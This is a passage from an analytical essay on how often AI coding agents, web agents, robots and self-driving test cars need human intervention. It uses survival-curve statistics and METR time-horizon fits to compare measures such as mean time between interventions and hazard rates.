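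In Baumann and colleagues' data, users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification, whereas Anthropic found the opposite. Claude Code asked in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, while users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2%. The users differ, since about 16% of all SWE-chat sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The studies may also define a question differently. Baumann and colleagues illustrate clarification with a dedicated question tool, whereas a model that reads whole transcripts can also recognise a question in ordinary text.

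### From turns to minutes and actions

An interruption rate of 5% means one interruption in 20 turns, and a rate of 9% means one in about 11. Total working time is the number of turns times their mean length, which cannot be calculated from the median alone. With a median of 45 seconds, the mean is 65 seconds on an exponential curve and 2.3 minutes on the Weibull curve with k = 0.57, so 20 turns would take 22 or 46 minutes respectively. With the mean of 4.3 minutes that Zhu and colleagues measured, they would take 86 minutes.

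Converting interruptions per turn to interruptions per minute also requires the mean turn length for new and experienced users separately. If experienced users' turns last 1.8 times as long as new users', both groups interrupt equally often per minute of work, even though experienced users interrupt 9% of turns and new users 5%.

Anthropic's June 2026 study measured the work between prompts in actions, such as reading a file or running a command. It covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, but about 5 when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Claude took about 8 actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the decisions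 about what to do.

Claude rated users' expertise from the transcript, using signs such as how precisely they framed their instructions. Expertise here means knowledge of the task at hand, so a long-time user of Claude Code can still be a novice at a particular task. But if new users' turns had 5 actions and experienced users' turns had 12, the interruption rates from the February study would be 1% per action for new users and 0.75% for experienced users. Experienced users would then interrupt more turns but let Claude take more actions between interruptions.

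Much of the difference between novices and experts reflects the kind of work they do. When Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale added 9% to the number of actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to a 41% increase, whereas the unadjusted number more than doubles.

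The distribution of actions has a long tail too. About one session in 50 averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, one in 270 averaged more than 200, and one in 2,300 averaged more than 500. If every action had a one-in-ten chance of being the last, only about one prompt in 38,000 would lead to more than 100 actions. An average that high over several prompts would be even rarer.

### Trust, product design and failure

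Much of this variation could have little to do with Claude's failures. In its February study, Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts the 42-minute turns with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable, since the horizon is based on how long tasks take humans. The changes in how people use the product are better evidence that stops depend on more than the model's ability.

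Product design can change how often Claude Code stops, even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would no longer ask for approval of each action unless users had chosen another default. An automated check reviews the actions instead. Users had been approving 97% of approval requests. An analyst who counted every request as a required intervention would see the mean free path suddenly increase.

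Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. Similarly, in the SWE-chat data, the last tool call in 14.7% of interrupted turns was the one that ends the planning stage, although this call makes up only about 0.15% of all tool calls. Users therefore often step in just before the agent starts to carry out its plan, when they have a specific plan to judge and changing it still takes little work.

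A human doesn't always step in when a turn ends. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a command, /goal, that lets a user set a condition for the work to be complete. After every turn, a fast model checks whether the condition is met, and if it isn't, Claude starts another turn. Ten consecutive five-minute turns would appear as short runs in the turn statistics, even though Claude had worked for 50 minutes without a human.

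The number of interruptions also depends on whether anyone is watching. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People who cannot follow an agent's work may interrupt it less, even when the work is going wrong.

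Yet many stops do reflect something that went wrong or that Claude lacked. The clearest examples are the 32% of interruptions in which users supplied missing context or corrections. If this share is the same for new and experienced users, such interruptions occur in about one in 63 of new users' turns and one in 35 of experienced users' turns. Including the cases in which Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, the figures are one in 41 and one in 23. For new users, the estimated number of turns between required interventions thus ranges from 20, if every interruption counts, to 63, if only those supplying missing context or corrections do.

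Short runs are also associated with poorer results. In Anthropic's June study, 15% of novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate and more advanced users. So novices may step in sooner partly because Claude's work is going badly, perhaps due to their own unclear instructions.

Interruptions also leave out problems that users raise only after a turn has ended. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something didn't work, about ten times the overall interruption rate of 4.5%. A language model labeled the pushback, and it agreed with human annotators on whether there was any in 79 of 100 test cases. It also counted changes of mind as corrections, so not every case was a failure. Still, if even a quarter of the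 pushback was necessary, most required interventions came after turns that an analyst counting only interruptions would have recorded as completed.

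## Interventions in other agents, robots and self-driving cars

Many agents used in business stop at a point their developers chose in advance, whereas the length of a Claude Code turn depends on what happens during the turn.

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the systems in the survey, 86 were in production or in a pilot. For 60 of these, respondents gave the number of steps the agent can take before it needs human input. The number was four or fewer for 47% of these 60 systems and ten or fewer for 68%.

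The interviews suggest that most of these limits are deliberate. Teams keep runs short because the problems are complex, the agent's planning is unpredictable or users need a quick answer. Some cap the number of steps or model calls, usually by rule of thumb. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had set the order of the work beforehand. One insurance agent always looks up a patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks, and it has freedom only within each task. Prototypes and research systems had looser limits than deployed ones, which suggests that the limits reflect how much risk a team accepts more than how far the agent could get.

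When an agent has a fixed limit, its survival curve drops to zero there instead of continuing to decline exponentially. If an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and must stop after ten steps, about 90% of its runs on long tasks reach the limit. To count these runs as censored, a team has to record whether the person who took over at the limit found anything wrong.

The survey's two percentages are shares of systems, grouped by the maximum number of steps an agent can take. They aren't points on a survival curve, which would need the number of steps each run actually took. An agent with a limit of ten may finish most of its tasks in three. If a constant hazard stopped 47% of runs within four steps, it would stop 80% within ten, well above the 68% in the survey, but this mismatch shows only that teams choose different limits.

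### When users take over a web agent

Someone watching an agent use a web browser can step in at any moment, so the timing of takeovers might reveal more about the hazard. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each with an agent they could pause, override and resume. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as comparing the mileage of two used cars, and chose the other ten themselves.

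The researchers treat an unbroken stretch of human steps as one intervention and calculate four measures for each user:

- Frequency is the number of interventions divided by the total number of steps.
- Intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- Position is how far into the task the average human step comes, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.
- The handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent takes over again.

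Frequency comes closest to a hazard, but it includes steps when the user was already in control, so no intervention could begin. If an agent takes the first eight steps and the user takes the last eight, the frequency is one in 16, while the estimated hazard is one in eight.

Guo and colleagues used these measures to sort the participants into four groups. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened. "Hands-on" users intervened often and relatively late in the task, and sometimes returned control to the agent. "Collaborative" users intervened earlier and consistently returned control. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves. Other users might not fit these types, because the clustering method produces as many groups as the researchers request, and with 20 participants the four groups average only five members each. Still, the participants clearly differed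 in how readily they intervened, so the same agent can have a different mean free path with each supervisor.

The position measure averages over every human step, so a user who takes over halfway through a task and finishes it scores about 0.75, while a user who steps in at the same point for a single step scores 0.5. The late interventions of takeover users therefore don't by themselves show that the hazard rises during a task. Testing for that would require the step at which each intervention began and the number of tasks in which the agent was still in control at that step.

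Users intervened mainly when the agent made a mistake or got stuck in a loop, when it acted against preferences they had often not stated, or when the website was too difficult for it, for example because of a captcha. Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict from the page, the history and the agent's proposed action whether the user would intervene. Training improved prediction by 61% to 63% over the untrained models. If every step carried the same risk, the page and the proposed action would not help predict interventions. The improvement is some evidence against a constant hazard, though part of it may come from the models learning how rare interventions are. In the training and test data, which exclude hands-off users, users intervened at about one step in eight.

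The tasks were too short to show much about long runs. They took seven to nine steps on average, roughly the same as the average interval between interventions, so many intervals ended when the task finished rather than with an intervention. The study's counts are also inconsistent. Its total of 1,476 human steps in 400 tasks is 3.7 per task, but it gives averages of 1.6 for the standard tasks and 0.9 for the others.

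### Interventions per request

Companies that publish data on interventions often give only the number per task, not the timing. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) is an example. It covers agents at Zafin, a banking software company, that worked on 49 requests for changes to two of the company's own products. A request took 7.8 cycles on average (median 5), where a cycle is one round of work by the agents or a human. People had to steer, correct or clarify the work 2.9 times per request on average (median 2).

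The mean exceeds the median because some requests needed much more help than most. A constant chance per cycle predicts the same gap, so the gap doesn't show that those requests were unusually hard. Suppose each cycle has a 37% chance of needing a human (2.9/7.8) and a 13% chance of being the last (1/7.8), regardless of what came before. Then 82% of requests would need at least one intervention, 59% at least two and 42% at least three. The median would be 2, as Zafin found. Almost exactly half of the requests would take five cycles or fewer, which also fits.

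A mean and a median are a weak test, however, because very different distributions can share both. If 40 requests had needed exactly two interventions and the other nine had needed seven each, the mean would still be 2.9 and the median 2, but the chance of an intervention would be far from constant.

The constant-chance model also predicts that 18% of requests, or about nine of the 49, would need no intervention, whereas Daya and colleagues report interventions in almost every case. The workflow may explain this, since it allowed for human review when a request came in, after planning and at the end. Interventions at fixed points would make the number vary less from request to request than it would by chance alone.

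The intervention rate also differed between the two products. The engine that calculates prices for banks needed 3.0 interventions in 6.7 cycles, or 45 per 100 cycles. The application that bankers use to negotiate deals needed 2.6 in 9.4 cycles, or 28 per 100. A single rate for the whole company would describe neither product well. Zafin could use the number of interventions and cycles for each request to check whether the rate is at least constant within each product.

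### Causes that disappear once someone fixes them

Some interventions change the agent's later behaviour. In *MatHarness*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) let a team of AI agents investigate a question about the copper–zinc alloys used as catalysts in making methanol, and logged every human intervention. Over several weeks, the agents made 13,679 tool calls and humans intervened 16 times. One of the 16 was the instruction that started the work. The other 15 average one per 912 tool calls.

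Nine of these were approvals and other rulings at decision points, such as whether to extend the study to alloys made mostly of zinc. Two changed the goal of the research. The remaining four were technical corrections. One dealt with a calculation that had resumed from a damaged file and kept restarting without making progress, even though the processor looked busy. The others set rules for which hardware to use, which processes the agents could shut down and which results to reject as physically implausible. The team turned all four into reusable instructions for the agents, and none of the problems recurred.

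If this always works, the total hazard from m faults that each have hazard λ starts at mλ and drops by λ whenever someone fixes one. With every technical fault removed, a second campaign of the same length would need 11 interventions after the initial instruction instead of 15. The average interval would grow by only 36%, from 912 to 1,244 tool calls, because most of the interventions are decisions that the designers left to humans.

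This is a projection, since Fei and colleagues ran only one campaign. None of the four problems recurred in that campaign, but this is weak evidence that the corrections worked. Suppose each problem would normally occur once per campaign and had first appeared halfway through. Even without corrections, there would be a 14% chance of seeing none of them again. A new research question could also expose new faults.

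The hazard can fall from one campaign to the next while the exponential law still holds within each one. If the agents keep the same instructions throughout a campaign and receive corrections only afterwards, each campaign can have its own constant hazard. The mean free path would then be longer in later campaigns, although the hazard wouldn't fall during any of them. In MatHarness, the corrections took effect during the campaign, so the hazard probably wasn't constant even within that single long project.

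### Robots that repeat one task

*Habilis-β* (Tommoro Robotics, 2026) measured the mean time between interventions directly. Tests of robot-control models usually reset the robot before every attempt, which hides errors that build up across attempts. Tommoro Robotics instead ran a two-armed robot for an hour as it repeatedly took an object from each of two bins and dropped both into a box moving past on a conveyor belt. If an attempt ran out of time or the operator had to abort it, that counted as an intervention, and the operator then reset the robot. The company divided the length of the run by the number of interventions, which is the estimator T/r.

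The Habilis-β paper compared its model with two publicly available ones, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. It trained each of these in two ways: on ordinary demonstrations that end in success, and on a mixture of unstructured play and recordings in which a person repeats the task without a break.

| Model | Training data | Tasks completed per hour | Mean time between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
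| π0.5 | Ordinary | 19 | 46.1 s | 19.6% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Ordinary | 33 | 53.7 s | 33.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Play and repetition | 63 | 78.2 s | 57.7% |
| π0.5 | Play and repetition | 79 | 94.6 s | 67.5% |
| Habilis-β | Play and repetition, sped up | 124 | 137.4 s | 82.7% |

Habilis-β needed about 26 interventions in its hour and π0.5 with ordinary training needed about 78, a difference far too large to be due to chance. π0.5 with the new training data needed about 38, and its difference from Habilis-β is less certain. If the two had the same underlying rate and interventions were independent, a gap at least this large would still occur about 17% of the time. The evidence that the new training data helped π0.5 is therefore stronger than the evidence that Habilis-β outperforms a competitor trained on similar data.

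The hazard per second cannot be constant in this test, because an attempt can time out only when its time limit expires. A constant chance of failure per attempt is more plausible. Habilis-β made about 150 attempts, which lasted 24 seconds on average, and failed 17% of them. If the chance of failure were constant, it would average 5.8 attempts per intervention, and the number of attempts would follow a geometric distribution, the equivalent of the exponential for whole steps.

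Tommoro Robotics' simulations show that a robot can need more interventions per hour without becoming less reliable per attempt. The company trained a version of Habilis-β on demonstrations with the slow movements between objects shortened. The robot's success rate rose slightly, from 76.8% to 78.5%, and tasks completed per hour more than doubled, from 250.5 to 572.6. But the mean time between interventions fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds, because the faster robot made more attempts per hour and so had more opportunities to fail.

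The company's reset rules suggest that failures may not be independent. Objects become harder to grasp as the bins empty, so the operator refills the bins if they are less than 10% full and the robot has just failed three times in a row. After five interventions in a row, the operator shuffles the objects. These rules keep a bad arrangement of objects from causing repeated failures, which might happen in a warehouse where nobody rearranges them. They also help weak models more often. The probability of five failures in a row is about 1 in 6,000 at Habilis-β's failure rate and about 1 in 3 at the failure rate of π0.5 with ordinary training.

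### How many agents one person can supervise

The interval between interventions matters partly because it determines how many machines one person can look after. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed measures for this in human–robot interaction. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long a human then needs to get it working well again, including the time to understand the situation. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can keep working:

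fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time)/interaction time.

If a coding agent works for 50 minutes between interventions and each intervention takes five minutes, one supervisor can handle 11 agents, a fan-out of 11. While the supervisor helps one agent, the other ten can work. Doubling the time between interventions raises the fan-out to 21 if interventions still take five minutes. If they also take twice as long, the fan-out stays at 11.

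The formula uses only averages, so it leaves out the time a machine spends waiting if it stops while the supervisor is busy with another. Suppose robots run for a mean of 137 seconds between interventions, as Habilis-β does, and a reset takes 20 seconds on average. The fan-out is 7.9, so one person should be able to supervise seven robots. If their stops were perfectly staggered, no robot would ever wait, and about 6.1 would be working at any moment. If they stop at random, with working times and reset times both exponentially distributed, a stopped robot waits 27 seconds on average before its reset begins, and an average of only 5.2 robots are working, even though the supervisor is idle 24% of the time. A company that plans its staffing from the mean alone will therefore overestimate how much its machines get done.

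### Self-driving cars in California, 2017 to 2019

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that AI agents still lack a long-term field record of their failures and the amount of work over which those failures occurred. Self-driving cars have such a record. California requires companies that test them with a human at the wheel to report each disengagement, which is when the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. The companies also report how far each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

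Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, analysed the disengagements of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. In their model, car i has disengagements on day t at a rate of

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t)xᵢ(t),

where xᵢ(t) is the distance it drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the rate per thousand miles, which all cars of a company share. If λ₀ is constant, the distance between disengagements follows the exponential law. The researchers fitted three standard curves for how λ₀ might change over time, along with a flexible curve that can take almost any shape.

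Only Zoox had a constant disengagement rate, at 0.59 per thousand miles, or an average of about 1,700 miles between disengagements. Over the two years, Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles and Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, but its starting rate is highly uncertain because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

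Pan, Hong and Xie, one of whom also worked on the earlier study, analysed the same records by month. They assumed that each company's rate changed by a fixed percentage every month and measured how much the monthly counts varied around that trend. If every mile driven in a month carries the same independent risk, the ratio of the count's variance to its mean should be close to 1.

| Company | Thousand miles | Disengagements | Per thousand miles | Change per month | Variance relative to mean |
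|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710 | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 1,279 | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 191 | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 98 | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 |

Once the trend was removed, disengagement counts for Cruise and Zoox varied about as much as a constant risk per mile would predict. Waymo's varied twice as much and Pony AI's three times as much. The risk at these two companies may have changed with the routes or the mix of cars, or disengagements may have come in clusters. After allowing for the extra variation, Pan, Hong and Xie could no longer distinguish the decline in Waymo's disengagement rate from no change, but the declines at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear.

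Zoox's data fit the exponential law best, with a steady rate and ordinary scatter, but 58 disengagements are too few to rule out a large change in the rate. The 95% interval for the monthly trend runs from a 3.6% fall to a 5.5% rise, so over 24 months the rate could have dropped by more than half or more than tripled.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether some of a company's cars were more prone to disengagements than others, and found little evidence that they were. If that is right, one rate can describe a whole fleet, which would make cars simpler to model than agents with many kinds of users and tasks. But at all four companies the cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each, too few to reveal moderate differences between cars.

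Both analyses measure whether the rate changed over months of testing, while engineers were improving the software. They do not test whether a car that has driven 500 miles without a disengagement is less likely to have one in the next mile. The reports give the day of each disengagement and each car's monthly mileage, so the exact distance between two disengagements is unknown. Even if the rate were constant from month to month, the chance of a disengagement per mile could still rise during every drive, for example because the test driver gets tired and takes over more readily.

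These rates are historical and are not a reliable guide to today's cars. They also depend on the judgement of the person in the driver's seat, who may take over unnecessarily or fail to notice a dangerous situation. California has since opened a separate programme for cars with nobody at the wheel to make that decision.

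## Success curves on benchmarks

In a benchmark, an agent works on a task alone and a program checks at the end whether it succeeded, so a supervisor's patience or caution doesn't affect the result. The program records only whether each attempt succeeded, not when a failed attempt went wrong, so analysts compare success rates across tasks of different lengths.

### How METR builds a curve

METR's main suite in 2026 had 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate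 instead.

Each model then attempts every task about six to eight times. These repeats add less information than independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

To these results METR fits a log-logistic curve, which METR sets out in a note of March 2026. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance of success at a task of human time t is

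p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t = h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls with length. METR chooses the h and β that make each model's results most probable, and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR's horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, so β is almost exactly 1 and the curve simplifies to 59/(59 + t). If we read this as a survival curve, the hazard is 1/(59 + t) per minute of human time, which falls from 1.7% at the start to half that at minute 59. METR's standard curve therefore implies a falling hazard for this model, as it does whenever β is 1 or less.

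### Longer tasks and wider errors

When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 in January, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The new tasks raised the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56 to 60.

METR's task suite soon had few tasks left that the best models could fail. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

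METR's 20 November update added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Results were much worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). A model can therefore have a week-long horizon on one kind of work and still fail at much shorter work of another kind.

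### The argument for a half-life

Ord used the original suite of 170 tasks. His argument starts with a task made up of equally long subtasks, all of which must succeed. If the subtasks are independent and equally likely to fail, the probability of success falls exponentially with the length of the task.

Ord's argument also works for subtasks of unequal length. It assumes only that the chance of completing a stretch of work depends on the total time a human would need for it, however the work is divided. An hour of work then carries the same risk of failure whether it is one task, six ten-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task and forty one-minute tasks. Because the chances of success multiply whenever the lengths add, success must fall exponentially with length, and the 50% horizon is a half-life in human time.

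Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six models and judged that they fitted about as well as the log-logistic ones, better for some models and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it is simpler, with one free parameter instead of two. He made the comparison by eye and called for a formal one.

His model also explained why METR had found nearly the same doubling time for the 50% and 80% horizons, 212 and 213 days. If the hazard halves every seven months, the horizon at every success rate doubles in the same period. This only weakly supports a constant hazard, because the doubling times would also match for any success curve that stretches in time without changing shape.

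Ord proposed the constant failure rate as a rough description and a baseline for measuring departures. He did not claim that the rate was precisely constant, or that the law would hold on other tasks. If it did hold, he suggested, agents probably fail long tasks because failing one subtask is enough to fail the whole task, and they are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The results for people also departed from a constant hazard. People succeeded on about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard predicts 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was above 20%. A Weibull curve through 50% and 20% at those lengths has k = 0.41. Ord wrote that people may repair their mistakes better than agents do, or that the pooled curve may mix people of different ability.

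### What two horizons imply about the shape

Under the exponential law, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. On a Weibull curve this ratio becomes 0.32^(1/k), so k can be calculated from any such pair of horizons. The table does this for three models. The GPT-5 figures are METR's original ones, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 follows from METR's March note.

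| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 70 min | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Ord regarded the first ratio as close to his prediction and within the margin of error. That was reasonable, since a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR found 15. The predictions are further off for GPT-5, at 44 minutes compared with METR's 25, and for Opus 4.6, at almost four hours compared with METR's 70 minutes.

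Errors in the task lengths account for some of the gap. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of about four of the true length. A task listed at one hour may take 20 minutes or three hours, and such errors make the curve look shallower than it is. If the hazard were constant but every length were an estimate of that quality, the 80% horizon would appear to be about 0.24 of the 50% horizon, and k would appear to be about 0.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio is no lower than that. GPT-5's is lower, even though most of METR's lengths come from timed attempts, which should be more accurate than estimates.

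An error that multiplies every length by the same factor moves the whole curve along the time axis and leaves k unchanged. The lengths may well contain such an error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that varies with length would change the curve's shape. For example, if METR's more skilled workers took on the harder tasks, the long tasks would look too short and k would come out too high. ErnestScribbler could not test for that with the available data.

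In the table, k also seems to fall as models improve, but this trend may come from the curve METR fits. A log-logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the fitted slope shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. In one check, METR changed Opus 4.6's results to successes on every task under 15 minutes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled its 80% horizon to over two hours. The implied k would rise from 0.49 to about 0.75.

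The March note also reports that correcting a mistake in METR's fitting procedure lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Estimates of Opus 4.6's horizon varied across reasonable curves by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut its 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it had done very well on a few machine-learning problems. A rough correction for noise in the task lengths gave 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 76 minutes at 80%, which implies k = 0.63. METR stresses how uncertain this correction is, but none of these adjustments brings k back to 1.

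METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results from the remaining families. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. Separate slopes added more noise than information, so there is good reason to distrust the differences in k between individual models. The Weibull curve predicted about as well as METR's standard curve.

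### Ord changes his mind

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton tested Ord's proposal by fitting Weibull curves to METR's results. The hazard rate is constant when the curve's shape parameter, k, equals 1, and falls over time when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model. In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded by the consistency of Hamilton's result across models. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

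Most models had a k of about 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. As models improved, k changed little, and progress came almost entirely from an increase in the curve's scale, which stretched it towards longer tasks. If an agent and a person have the same 50% horizon, these values give the person a 22% chance of success and the agent 9% on tasks eight times as long as that horizon. A constant hazard would give 0.4%. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, the agent has an 84% chance and the person 74%.

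Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average, but its estimated k was similar to that of other models. This puzzled him, and he suspected noise. His suspicion is consistent with METR's later finding that the data hardly support separate slopes.

Since pooling tasks with different constant hazards also gives a k below 1, Ord's original mechanism could still operate within each task.

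### Fits that agree in the middle

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve, which fitted only slightly better. Most of the information in the data concerns success rates between about 20% and 80%, where the two curves nearly coincide. The next table extends three curves that share GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes. The log-logistic and Weibull curves also share GPT-5's 80% horizon.

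| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 44 min | 21 min | 2 min | 0.8% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.81 | 25 min | 9 min | 29 s | 17% |
| Weibull, k = 0.67 | 25 min | 8 min | 14 s | 8% |

Even when the log-logistic and Weibull curves share two points, their 99% horizons differ by a factor of two, as do their success rates on 16-hour tasks. Curves fitted to a whole set of results may not share the 80% point, and the gap can then be much larger. Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic one. For example, suppose a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and a log-logistic curve with β = 1.13 have the same 50% horizon. Their success rates differ by at most six percentage points on tasks between half and twice that length, but their 99% horizons differ twentyfold.

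Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he mainly concludes that nobody knows which curve is right, so the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain. The choice of curve also affects forecasts. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon reaches a given length 22 months after the 50% horizon with an exponential curve, and 37 months after it with a Weibull curve where k is 0.6.

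More data on short tasks would narrow the range, but a smooth curve may be the wrong description. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models with a flexible curve that converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Under a constant hazard, success would fall sharply over that range, so a model that succeeds at 95% of two-minute tasks should succeed at only 46% of half-hour ones. The flexible curve predicted held-out results better than a log-logistic with a shared slope, which had done best in METR's comparison. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the choice of curve matters less for the newest models.

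### From success to interventions

A success curve gives the chance that an agent completes a whole task of a given length without help. This is already useful to someone who delegates whole tasks and checks only the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines such work inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, so slightly more than half would need a human at some point. The rate depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

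Horizons on such work also seem far shorter than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates METR's measurements to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make the internal figure about 12 minutes. He estimated the benchmark figure from a different index of AI ability, so the exact ratio means little. If the 12 minutes and the 46% describe the same agents and both use human time, they imply a k between 0.4 and 0.55, again well below 1.

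None of these figures shows when an agent first needs a human, because an agent that fails a ten-hour task may have gone wrong in the first minute or the last. To turn a success curve into a survival curve for runs, we have to assume that the first part of a long task is as hard as a complete task of that length. Under this prefix assumption, the chance that an agent is still on course two hours into a ten-hour task equals its chance of completing a two-hour task. The assumption is safe for a beam passing through a slab, because the first centimetre of a thick slab is no different from a slab one centimetre thick. But the first two hours of a large software project may differ a great deal from a two-hour project, which has to end in a working product.

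Under the prefix assumption, the mean free path is the area under the success curve. It is even more sensitive to the curve's far tail than the 99% horizon is to the near end. For GPT-5, the mean free path is 3.3 hours of human time on the exponential curve and 5.3 hours on the Weibull curve. On the log-logistic curve with any β of 1 or less, which includes GPT-5's, it is infinite because the chance of success falls too slowly for the area to be finite. METR's suite has no tasks over 30 hours that could rule out any of these answers. Even a correct figure would be in human time, not the agent's running time.

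The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a reason to doubt the prefix assumption. If the success curve were a survival curve, an agent that got through the first two minutes of a day-long task would almost never go wrong in the next 28. More probably, METR's half-hour tasks happen to be about as hard for AI as its two-minute ones, so the curve doesn't measure the risk at minute 20 of a longer task.

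## Tasks that differ in difficulty

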